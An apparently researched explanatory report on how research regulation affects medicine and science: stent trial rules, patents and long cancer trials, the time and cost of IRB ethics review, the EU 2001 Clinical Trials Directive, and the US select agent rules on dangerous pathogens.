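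They then modelled how hospitals choose stents and how testing costs affect which companies enter the market. Total benefit was greatest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than the European rules required, which was about what the FDA already required. Longer trials would have raised the benefit to Europe by up to 3 to 7 percent. If the FDA had relaxed its testing to the European level, the benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent, because European doctors would no longer have had the American results.

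Peltzman found little value in the 1962 law's proof of efficacy, but Grennan and Town's results are evidence against extending that view to every product, because they measured a benefit from evidence that a device works. Rogers assigned no value to this benefit when he weighed the costs and benefits of moving a device to a lighter class. Both Rogers and Grennan and Town found that stricter testing means fewer products.

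The stent result comes from one crowded market where cardiologists follow trials closely. Both regions required evidence of safety, so it can't show what would happen without that requirement. In a London School of Economics blog post, Grennan and Town advised caution in extrapolating from stents. In their model, longer trials are more worthwhile when existing products are good, because patients lose less by waiting. The case for a long trial would be weaker for the first treatment of an untreated disease.

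### Long trials and early cancers

Testing rules can also affect which patients companies try to help. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much longer when the patients are not very ill. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread and took 3 years, while the other enrolled men with early, localised cancer and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a public agency, paid for the long one.

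An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin trials. An 18-year trial would leave about two years of protected sales, although a 1984 law restores up to five years to some drugs. Budish and colleagues express the company's choice as a simple condition. It goes ahead if

M × π ≥ c

where π is the yearly profit under patent, c is the cost of getting the drug to market, and M is the number of years of protected sales it can expect, with later years counting for less. Society gains from the drug if

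T × v ≥ c

where v is the drug's yearly value to society and T is the number of years before something better replaces it, discounted in a similar way. A longer trial reduces both M and T, but M falls faster because the patent keeps running, and it reaches zero when the trial takes 20 years. If managers are too impatient for profits, M falls faster still. Some drugs will therefore pass society's test and fail the company's, and this is more likely when the trial is long.

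To see whether companies behave this way, the economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials.

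That pattern could have another explanation, such as treatments for early cancers being harder to improve. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA has long accepted measurements of blood cells and bone marrow as evidence that a drug works. Such substitutes for survival, called surrogate endpoints, make trials much shorter. The FDA relied on them for 92 percent of the blood cancer drugs in the sample and 53 percent of the others.

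Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same number of trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in those cases too.

Everyone benefits from faster results, so preferring short trials isn't necessarily a mistake. The economists compared private with public funding to see whether companies favored short trials too strongly. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded ones by about 13 percent. About 120 trials lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them were publicly funded. The registry names no sponsor for about half of its trials,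 so this comparison is less reliable than the one with blood cancers.

The size of the effect is uncertain but probably large. Budish and colleagues estimate that each year cut from the wait raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. They also found that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers that started with the same survival rate. If the other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival would have been about 13 points higher on average, adding roughly one year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion.

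Only part of this estimated value of faster evidence can be attributed to regulation. Without a good surrogate, the only way to find out whether a drug prolongs the lives of people with early cancer is to wait. A bad surrogate could mislead. For example, levels of the protein PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers them may not help anyone live longer. The economists can't tell how much of the missing research is due to patents and how much to impatient managers. Congress could address the part due to patents by starting the period of protection when a drug is approved, which would make long trials more attractive without lowering the standard of proof.

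## How much time and money does ethics review of human studies take?

Researchers have timed ethics reviews in several countries and calculated what review boards cost to run. They know much less about how much harm the reviews prevent or how many worthwhile studies they stop.

### The route through a board

A hospital doctor who wants to compare two treatments for a common infection writes a protocol, which sets out who will take part and what will happen to them, and a consent form for the patients to sign. *Reducing the Time for IRB Reviews* (2017) describes three routes a study can then take. Exempt studies need little or no review. A single member of the review board can approve an expedited study, such as one that only collects saliva. Riskier studies, including the doctor's trial, go to the full board.

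Ethics committees usually ask for changes before approving a study. Of 976 protocols that 25 French committees approved in 1994, 31 percent needed no changes, according to *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*. The median time from submission to approval was 16 days for those protocols, 27 days for protocols that needed minor changes, and 48 days for protocols that needed major ones.

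The doctor also has to go back to the board to change the study later. In the Icahn School of Medicine's *IRB 2023 Annual Dashboard*, the median wait was 55 days for a new study that went to the full board and 40 days for a change to an existing one. Changes that qualified for expedited review took 7 days.

### How long approval takes

An accrediting body for American ethics boards found that full review took a median of 39 days in 2015. British committees averaged 33 days per application across 1,386 applications in 2012 and 2013, according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, cites a longer average of 77 days in the Australian state of New South Wales in 2012. Applications spent 45 of those days with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who had to respond to the committee.

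A two-month wait adds about 6 percent to a three-year cancer trial, but it could use up most of a student's summer project.

Average review times don't distinguish inefficient boards from boards that receive harder studies, so the best evidence on differences between boards comes from researchers who sent the same protocol to many of them.

| What the boards reviewed | Boards | Time to approval |
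|---|---|---|
| Observation of brain-injury patients, Europe | 66 | median 114 days, range 1 to 535 |
| Genetic study of critically ill patients, Europe | committees in 18 countries | median 1.5 months, over 2 years in Hungary |
| One study at many hospitals | 68 | range 1 to 303 days |
| Two clinical studies in vulnerable patients | 34 | median 38.5 days, range 0 to 130 |
| Quality-improvement study, United States | 14 | average 14 days |

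The brain-injury study only observed patients. Boards in Serbia and Romania approved it in a day, while one British centre waited 535 days, according to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*. Central approval was slower, taking a median of 138 days compared with 50 for local approval. Approval of the genetic study took about equally long in countries with and without central approval, according to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*.

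Boards also disagreed about how much review the same study needed. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, a trade report from Relias Media, reported that some of the 68 hospitals exempted the study, most gave it expedited review and 17 percent sent it to the full board. The expedited reviews took longer than the full ones. Of the 14 American boards in Patel, Stevens and Puga's *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (2013), 12 used expedited review and two used the full board. Eleven required documented consent.

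*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that some boards answered at once and others took four months, although none objected to either of its two protocols. A slow review therefore did not necessarily mean that a board had found a problem. Some of the variation in review time may come from the local researchers, who also differ in how quickly they answer questions.

Silberman and Kahn (2011) searched for all original data on how ethics review burdens researchers, and found 52 studies. They counted something as a burden only if it did nothing to protect participants. In these studies, waiting for approval had delayed some projects, boards had asked for different and even competing revisions to identical protocols, and some boards' decisions had conflicted with federal guidance. They concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size.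 They made one exception, for research at several centres, where separate reviews by several local boards were likely to be burdensome.

Most federally funded American studies that run at several sites now need only one board's approval, but the National Academies reported in 2025 that some institutions still do their own reviews as well. Researchers can also face two privacy standards, because a set of patient records can count as anonymous under the Common Rule and as identifiable under the medical privacy law HIPAA. The report offered more than a dozen options for regulating human research, including making the FDA the only regulator of clinical investigations and having agencies collect data on whether the single-board policy is working.

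Similar advice has had little effect before. In 2016 Congress passed a law calling for a board to vet new research rules, but the government never created it, according to *Simplify Research Regulations*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by the chair and the director of the 2025 study.

### What the boards cost

Jeremy Sugarman, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues surveyed 63 American academic medical centres in 2002 about the cost of their ethics review boards. The median was $741,920 a year, and costs ranged from $171,014 to $4.7 million, according to the trade report *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* (2005). The largest items were staff salaries, with a median of $463,107, and board members' time, at $219,349. Members were unpaid at 43 percent of the centres, so Sugarman's team estimated their hours and what someone with their qualifications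 would earn.

A centre with the median cost and 500 new protocols a year would spend about $1,500 per new protocol, although part of that money goes on overseeing studies from earlier years. This adds little to the cost of a clinical trial but may exceed the whole budget of a student's survey.

Expedited reviews cost more per protocol than full reviews, on average across all the centres. The board's chair or a colleague the chair appoints has to do them, and their time may be more expensive. Staff also have to do the same preparation as for a full review. Moving a study to a lighter form of review therefore may not save a centre much unless it also reduces the preparation.

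The survey measured the boards' costs and not the hours that researchers spend on their applications.

### How much of the 40 percent is ethics review?

The estimate that American academics spend more than 40 percent of their research time on administration comes from surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covers 13,453 scientists with federal grants, who said that on average 42 percent of their time on federal projects went to meeting requirements, the same share as in 2005. Only 26 percent of those invited replied, and people annoyed by paperwork may have been more likely to reply.

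Grant proposals and reports account for more than half of the 42 percent. Scientists spent 15.4 percent of their research time writing proposals and 7.6 percent writing reports. The remaining 19.3 percent covered up to 23 kinds of duty. The most common were managing budgets, managing staff and certifying how much time people had spent on each grant, none of which concerns safety or ethics.

The survey doesn't report the hours spent on ethics review, but it allows a rough comparison between scientists who had only the three common duties and those who also had duties related to research on people, such as ethics review and medical privacy.

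| Share of research time | Common duties only | Common duties plus research on people |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | 60% | 59% |
| Writing proposals | 13% | 17% |
| Approvals and other administration before the award | 4% | 6% |
| Administration after the award | 14% | 13% |
| Progress and final reports | 9% | 5% |

The two groups had almost the same amount of time for active research. The group that studied people spent two percentage points more of its federal project time on the category that includes applying for approvals. For someone who spends 20 hours a week on federal projects, that is 24 more minutes a week.

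This probably understates the burden of ethics review. The groups work in different fields and have different funders. Those who studied people also spent less time on reports, which may hide extra time spent on ethics review. The survey measured only hours of work, so it missed the effects of waiting for approval.

Of the 44 percent of surveyed scientists who dealt with a review board, 69 percent said it took at least "some" time away from research. Preparing protocols and consent forms took the most time, followed by revising them. In the comments, 843 of 6,105 respondents named ethics review among their worst frustrations, and a common complaint was that boards treated low-risk studies like clinical trials. The time ratings are hard to convert into hours because "some" can mean an afternoon or a month.

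Safety and ethics rules seem to account for less than half of the 40 percent, and ethics review for only a small part even among scientists who study people, so abolishing review boards would leave most of the paperwork in place.

### Does the burden lead to less research?

Of 1,143 French study protocols from 1994, ethics committees rejected 16 and researchers withdrew 48 before approval. Together these are less than 6 percent of the total, and researchers may have withdrawn some for reasons other than the review. The figures leave out studies that researchers never submitted.

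Delays in approval can also stop research. Hungary's approval for the European genetic study came too late to recruit any centres there. *Improving the process of research ethics review* cites reports of centres that dropped out of trials because approval took too long, and of delays that made recruiting difficult for studies tied to a particular season. These cases don't show how often delay stops research.

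A better test would compare the output of researchers subject to ethics review with that of similar researchers who were not, but none of the studies described here did this. It would be hard because nearly all American universities that take federal money review research on people, and many apply the same process to studies without federal funding. The best remaining option is to study changes in the rules, such as the wider exemptions that took effect in 2019 or the trials law that Europe adopted in 2001.

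### Counting lives lost to delay

In 2011, Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer at Baylor College of Medicine, and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan tried to estimate how many people die because ethics rules delay medical research. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in about 17,200 heart attack patients between 1985 and 1987. British doctors could enrol patients after briefly mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. About 6,000 patients enrolled in Britain and about 400 in the much larger United States.

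Whitney and Schneider assumed that the American consent rules caused this gap. If the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain, the trial would have finished about eight months earlier. As Hunter sets it out, their estimate of the American deaths this delay caused is

19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

In 1987, 760,000 Americans went to hospital with heart attacks, and 31 percent of them were suitable for the drug, or about 19,600 a month. The estimate uses this monthly figure, the drop in the share of patients who died, and uptake, which is the share of suitable patients who began to receive the treatment because of the trial. Multiplying the rounded numbers gives about 6,600, and using the unrounded drop of 5.55 percentage points gives the published total.

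The estimate depends heavily on how long the delay was. An earlier estimate by British researchers involved in the trial used six months, which would give about 4,900 deaths. If American doctors had recruited as many patients per head as British ones, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and the total would be about 16,300. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that they couldn't prove how much of the delay the consent rules had caused.

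Hunter objects that most of this delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers should do whether or not a board requires it. Few people would now defend enrolling heart attack patients without telling them much about the trial. On this view, only the time spent on procedure should be attributed to regulation. Applying the same formula to the 77-day wait in New South Wales would give 2,087 deaths.

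ISIS-2 was also exceptional because it found a treatment that greatly reduced deaths from a very common condition. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider made this point, but others have used their argument to support much broader claims. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Whitney estimated in a later book that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. Delays to three or four trials like ISIS-2 would be enough to reach the second figure, so that estimate depends on how often such trials happen.

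Hunter's last objection is that researchers work on something else while they wait for approval. One project starts late, but the total amount of research, and so presumably the number of lives saved, hardly changes.

That is a good reply to the claim that review reduces the amount of research, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about deaths. If every study starts 77 days late, the same number of new treatments may arrive each year, but each arrives 77 days later than it could have. An Australian team estimated this kind of loss for cancer in 2007. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and improving survival saved about 360 more people every year. A two-month ethics review would delay a sixth of a year's improvement, or about 60 lives a year. This assumes that all the improvement came from research that waited for such a review, but some of it surely came from other countries'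 trials or from changes outside medicine. The loss is also smaller if researchers can apply for approval of their next study while they finish the current one, which is easier for a large trial group than for a student with one project.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of ethics boards argue that the harm goes beyond delay. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) use historical and recent cases to argue that American oversight has entered an era of "Hyper-Protectionism", in which the harm to science far outweighs the protection that participants gain. They propose principles to restore the balance. Their cases illustrate how a board can overreach, but they were chosen for that purpose, so they can't show how common overreach is.

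*The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) suggests that review boards would become stricter over time because they can impose burdens on researchers without bearing them, and they face little resistance when they go too far. The essay predicts that review will drive away some kinds of researcher, steer others towards topics and methods that are easier to get approved, and reduce the number of studies that repeat earlier work. A count of papers could miss such a change in the direction of research. These are predictions, and the essay calls for someone to measure the burdens.

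Defenders of review point to what happened without it. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The scandal led Congress to pass the 1974 law behind today's review boards. Tuskegee shows how badly researchers can treat people when nobody independent can stop them. It is weaker evidence of how much harm boards prevent now, because the law and doctors' attitudes to consent have also changed.

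Defenders also argue that researchers cause many of the delays. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes a study of 33 protocols that needed at least two full board reviews and 244 that went faster. Most of the delays came from protocols that did not describe the research adequately. The boards also contributed, because some of their letters were hard to understand and some reviewers raised problems in the second or third round that they had missed in the first. At the 14 American sites that Patel and colleagues studied, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, three times as long as the boards took to approve them. But Patel and colleagues think that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules may have caused the late submissions, so regulation may also be responsible for some of the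 time researchers lose before applying.

### Why the benefits are hard to measure

Estimating how many lives review saves would first require knowing how many people are harmed in research, and the United States has no complete count. Hunter quotes earlier researchers complaining that nobody could say with authority how many people take part in studies or how many die as a result. Serious harm is also so rare that comparing a few boards would be unlikely to reveal a difference. And if a doctor drops a dangerous idea because a board would refuse it, there is no record of the harm avoided.

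Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews at ten large American medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of them. But when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21 percent of the reviews did not address how to reduce it, and half did not compare the risks with the benefits. Boards may therefore spend much of their effort on wording and too little on risk, which would burden researchers while protecting patients poorly.

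Even a complete record of boards' decisions would not show whether those decisions were good. Committees' letters to applicants show which harms they tried to prevent, most of them minor, but preventing a harm counts as a benefit only if the committee was right to worry about it. Hunter gives the example of an international study whose New Zealand researchers complained that their ethics committee was overzealous. The committee may have delayed a harmless study, or it may have been the only one to notice the risks.

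## Did Europe's 2001 clinical trials law reduce the number of trials?

Directive 2001/20/EC, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in April 2001, put nearly all drug trials in the European Union under common rules from May 2004. Researchers at public hospitals warned that their own trials would dwindle or even stop. Member states had three years to write the directive into national law, but France and the Netherlands took about five.

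Before the directive, each country had its own system. In Germany a sponsor only had to notify the authorities of a trial, and in Britain tests on healthy volunteers needed no approval. Under the directive, a trial could start only if an ethics committee had given a favourable opinion and the national medicines authority had not objected. The committee had up to 60 days to decide. Every drug trial also had to follow good clinical practice, an international standard for designing, recording and reporting trials. Drug companies had followed it for years, but most university researchers had not.

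### Why academic trials were more exposed

Universities, hospitals and charities, rather than companies, run about 40 percent of European drug trials, often to find out which of several existing treatments works best. The preamble called for taking account of the special position of these trials, but most of the directive's requirements applied to all sponsors.

Each trial needed one sponsor, the person or organisation responsible for running it. The sponsor had to hold insurance or an equivalent guarantee to cover harm to participants and, according to Science Business' *Clinical trials directive holding back research*, had to pay for the medicine under test. A company can do this easily, but a loose network of doctors at 20 hospitals may struggle to agree on which hospital will take responsibility for the whole trial.

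The duties also took little account of risk. The European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the “Clinical Trials Directive” 2001/20/EC* (2012) gives the example of a trial comparing two approved medicines, each used for its approved purpose. The patients would have received one of the two anyway, so the trial added almost no danger. Its sponsor still had to buy insurance and write an annual safety report, as did the sponsor of a trial of a drug that nobody had taken before.

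A trial in several countries needed a separate application in each, usually to both the national authority and an ethics committee. National authorities seldom disagreed about whether a trial could go ahead, but in about 80 percent of international trials they raised different questions or objections. A change that one country requested could mean amending the applications in all the others. One trial at 280 sites required copying 100,000 pages.

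The directive made no exception for emergency patients too ill to consent, so a doctor had to find a legal representative before trial treatment could begin. McMahon, Conway, MacDonald and colleagues report in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (2009) that Britain did not resolve this problem until 2006.

### The fall of 25 percent

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which was to replace the directive, reported that trial applications fell by 25 percent between 2007 and 2011. This is weak evidence that the law reduced the number of trials, because 2007 was three years after it took effect. The EU's trial database began in 2004, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

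Under the directive, the number of trials in the database rose 27 percent, from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007. A 25 percent drop from that peak gives about 3,800 trials in 2011, only 5 percent fewer than in 2005. Late adoption in France and the Netherlands may have kept the early counts low. Even so, a law that took effect in 2004 does not readily explain a decline that began after 2007. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* adds that Germany's own statistics hardly show the decline, since applications fell slightly at one of its two agencies and rose at the other.

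The Commission considered other causes of the decline, but argued that cuts in public research budgets came too late to affect the figures and that drug companies were not doing less research overall. It thought the directive had helped cause the decline but was not solely to blame.

### Cost and delay

The Commission also reported that the delay in launching a trial had grown by 90 percent, to 152 days, and that companies' insurance fees had risen by 800 percent. Both figures come from the European Forum for Good Clinical Practice's *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009), an EU-funded survey that compared 2003 with 2007.

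| Average per organisation | 2003 | 2007 | Change | Change after weighting | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | | | | | |
| Days from final plan to first patient | 115 | 152 | +32% | +89% | Yes |
| Staff working on applications | 1.9 | 3.9 | +103% | +107% | No |
| Yearly insurance cost | €103,390 | €489,035 | +373% | +814% | No |
| **Academic sponsors** | | | | | |
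| Days from final plan to first patient | 144 | 178 | +24% | +33% | Yes |
| Staff working on applications | 1.5 | 2.8 | +89% | +98% | Yes |

The weighted figures count the kinds of organisation that were scarce among the respondents more heavily, and among companies these were the small ones. Several small companies reported very large increases in delay, which pushed the weighted rise to 89 percent. The Commission combined that percentage with the unweighted 152 days, which wrongly suggests that companies used to need only about 80 days. The insurance figure is based on 20 companies. Academic sponsors' insurance costs rose by about 20 percent, which could be due to chance.

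The increase in staff at academic sponsors is the best supported of these results. The average academic sponsor went from one and a half people working on applications to nearly three. The Commission's proposal called this a 98 percent increase in administrative costs, but the survey had measured staff. The extra staff could be a heavy burden for a hospital department that runs two trials a year.

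National authorities do not seem to have caused the longer delay. Their average decision time fell after the law, to 49 days in 2007. Sponsors must have lost the time elsewhere, for example in preparing applications or getting hospitals ready. The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much the delay would have grown without the law.

### Six countries compared

In *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (2012), Markus Hartmann, an independent consultant, collected national figures from the six countries that each authorised more than 500 drug trials a year. He compared the average for the three years before each country adopted the directive with the average for the three years after.

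| | All applications per year, before → after | Academic applications per year, before → after | Average yearly change, 2001–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 587 → 744 | 153 → 260 | +5.0% |
| Spain | 576 → 626 | 130 → 104 | +2.5% |
| Netherlands | 697 → 597 | 292 → 246 | −1.9% |
| Germany | 1,497 → 1,428 | no full series | −2.3% (not significant) |
| France | 1,165 → 973 | 310 → 247 | −3.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1,248 → 832 | 592 → 256 | −5.3% |

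The British figures leave out the earliest trials, mostly on healthy volunteers. In Germany, sponsors rushed to notify authorities of trials in the months before the stricter system began, which inflated the earlier count, but that count also left out many small studies that did not require notification.

Under the same directive, the number of trials rose by a quarter in Italy and fell by a third in Britain. Academic trials accounted for four-fifths of the British fall. But the Department of Health was already worried about a decline that it dated from 2003, and Britain was making other changes. Many local hospital trusts set up their own scientific committees, so a trial at several hospitals needed several more approvals beyond those the directive required. Hartmann thinks these national problems made the directive's effect worse.

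In Italy, by contrast, academic trials increased because the government put money and effort into them. It waived their fees for ethics committees and the national agency, made provision for the cost of trial medicines, and funded independent research with a 5 percent levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. But in 2009 it set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions responded by limiting the number of trials their staff could start, and academic trials fell for the first time in nine years. Insurance costs therefore probably did affect the number of trials, although the Europe-wide figures for those costs are poor.

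### Denmark's earlier decline

Hartmann's figures start in 2001, too late to show whether the decline was already under way. In *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark*, Berendt, Håkansson, Bach and colleagues (2008) examined applications to the Danish medicines agency going back to 1993.

Danish academic applications fell from 147 in 1993 to 86 in 2005, then rose to 107 in 2006. Company applications fell from 262 to 174, then rose to 229. Both had been falling steadily for a decade, and neither dropped noticeably when the directive arrived. Researchers were not ignoring the law, since the share of academic trials that planned outside checks on their records rose from 33 percent in 2003 to 98 percent in 2005, according to the Danish version of the paper. The typical number of participants hardly changed, so researchers had not switched to fewer, larger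 trials.

Berendt and colleagues credit special units at Danish university hospitals, which had given academic researchers free help with good clinical practice since the 1990s. The units needed about five staff per million inhabitants. Austria had none, and at one large Austrian university hospital academic research fell by 66 percent after the law while company trials held steady. Norway and Sweden fell in between. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing a whole country with a single hospital. Berendt and colleagues also had only two years of data after the change and couldn't explain the rise in the second year.

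Later Danish figures fit their account fairly well. The Danish Health and Medicines Authority's *Clinical trials of medicines in humans* reports 259 applications in 2012, 153 of them from companies. That leaves 106 from researchers, nearly the same number as in 2006.

### From trials to registries

Elsewhere, academic groups did start fewer trials. According to *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*, the number of Finnish drug trials without a company sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010. The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, an academic network, started 23 studies in 2003 and 10 in 2007.

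The German society for childhood cancer is the most extreme case. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* reports that the society had 33 open studies of how best to use existing treatments in 2002 and 2 in 2017. Over the same years, its registries, which record how patients fare without assigning them to a treatment, went from 1 to 28. The directive did not cover studies that only observe patients, so research seems to have shifted toward them. Doctors kept collecting data but ran far fewer of the studies that could best show which treatment was better. Other things may also have contributed over those fifteen years.

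### Growth outside Europe

Trial numbers grew quickly in countries the directive did not cover. Hartmann reports that over roughly the same decade they grew by an average of 7 percent a year in the United States, 8 percent in Canada, 4 percent in Japan and 30 percent or more in China and South Korea. Company applications in the EU grew by about 11 percent in total between 2003 and 2007, compared with the 31 percent they would have grown at the American rate.

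Those countries probably aren't a fair control group, though if they were, the directive would have held Europe back a good deal. China and South Korea had only recently adopted international trial standards, and companies were moving trials from both Europe and North America to cheaper countries with many patients. Europe may also have been falling behind before 2004, as Denmark's record suggests. By 2012, 65 percent of the patient data in the main trials behind EU-wide drug applications came from outside the EU. Academic sponsors can seldom move a trial abroad, so the Commission concluded that they don't run it when the rules are too demanding.

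### How much was due to the law?

The evidence does not show that the directive reduced the number of company trials in its first few years, although it may have slowed growth.

Academic trial applications in Spain, France and the Netherlands together fell 18 percent between Hartmann's two periods, from 732 a year to 597. Danish academic applications fell by about 4.5 percent a year between 1993 and 2005, which would amount to 13 to 17 percent over the three or four years between those periods. If the three countries were following the Danish trend, most of their decline would have happened without the directive. This estimate is rough because it relies on the trend in one small country and counts some international trials more than once, so the law's real share could be a good deal larger.

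Academic applications in Britain fell by 57 percent, far more than any such trend could explain. Some of that fall must be due to new rules, but the figures don't show how much came from the directive and how much from changes that British hospitals made at the same time.

### A second law, and a third

The Commission responded with a 2012 proposal that became Regulation 536/2014. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each country must pass its own law to implement a directive. Under the proposal, a sponsor would file one application through an EU portal, and the countries involved would assess the science together, led by one of them. Each country would still decide for itself on matters such as consent and the suitability of its hospitals. A country that missed its deadline would be treated as having agreed. Several institutions could share the sponsor's role, and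 trials that added little or no risk beyond that of ordinary treatment would need no special insurance.

The European Parliament adopted the regulation in April 2014. It was due to apply from 2016 but did not apply until 31 January 2022. According to *Clinical Trial Authorisation*, a review of the French regulator's experience, French authorisations fell by 23 percent between 2015 and 2017. EU law did not change in that period, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing a drop of similar size after 2007 to the 2001 law.

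The new system has disappointed people too. The law firm Sidley wrote in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) that sponsors still faced long and variable timelines and parallel ethics reviews. In December 2025 the Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025), which would amend the regulation. According to LexBlog, it would cut the time limit for reviewing an international trial from 106 days to 75, and to as few as 47 in some cases. It would also create a category of minimal-intervention trials with simpler procedures. Member states were still discussing these changes in July 2026, while a pilot scheme tested faster joint reviews.

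A 75-day limit on trial authorisation would make Europe competitive with the United States and China, according to an analysis for the European drug industry's association reported in Quotidiano Sanità's *Sperimentazioni cliniche. Con il Biotech Act autorizzazioni in 75 giorni* (2026). But the industry expects trials to keep starting slowly once they reach hospitals, according to Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026), and a faster review would not shorten that delay. In 2007, national authorities took an average of 49 days to decide, but companies needed 152 days to enrol their first patient.

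## Did US rules on dangerous pathogens make research on them less productive?

Europe's 2001 directive covered nearly every drug trial, which left researchers with few good comparisons. The American rules on select agents cover only listed pathogens and toxins, so work on unlisted microbes can serve as a control group. M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made that comparison in 2010. They found that scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, but far fewer per dollar.

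### From shipments to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. Its staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about slow delivery. No law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) describes the government's response. Stephen Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he has some stake in the argument. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before shipping or receiving any of 42 listed agents, but they could keep existing stocks without reporting them.

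In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had sent or received the bacterium since 1997. Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended registration to everyone who possesses or uses a listed agent, and the list grew to include pathogens of animals and plants.

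Since then, an institution has had to name each person who needs access, and the FBI checks that person's fingerprints and records. The institution also keeps an inventory, which inspectors compare with what is in the freezers. Government officials approve and track each transfer to another laboratory.

The rules grew stricter again after the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a long-serving researcher at the Army's own infectious disease institute. In 2012 the government put 13 agents in a top tier. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers, an alarm system and guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes, and they must keep assessing whether each worker is trustworthy. The government added another rule in 2017 because Defense Department laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that might still have been alive. Laboratories that kill samples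 for use outside containment must now show by their own tests that their method works.

There are published criteria for adding an agent to the list, but Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, found no clear public procedure for removing one or moving it out of the top tier.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that when the government published the new rules in December 2002, it expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. By September 2009 the National Academies counted 388 registered institutions and 13,609 approved people. The forecast may have been too high, but some institutions may also have given up their stocks. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections instead of registering them. Morse replies that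 officials worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many had already disappeared for lack of money.

### More papers and more newcomers

Dias and colleagues counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the new laws, excluding papers the rules would not affect, such as review articles. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

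Some effects that critics had predicted did not appear. Funding and the number of papers a year on the two select agents both rose markedly. Although a few well-known scientists had announced that they were quitting, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports "no mass exodus" from the field. Even after allowing for the extra money, Dias and colleagues found an influx of new scientists into work with live pathogens, but not into *Klebsiella* research. The work also spread to more institutions, and Army laboratories collaborated with others more than before.

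But many of the newcomers did not stay. Author turnover rose among select agent researchers but not among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse thinks some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. That could happen in any field that suddenly takes on many students, so the turnover may be due more to the new money than to the rules.

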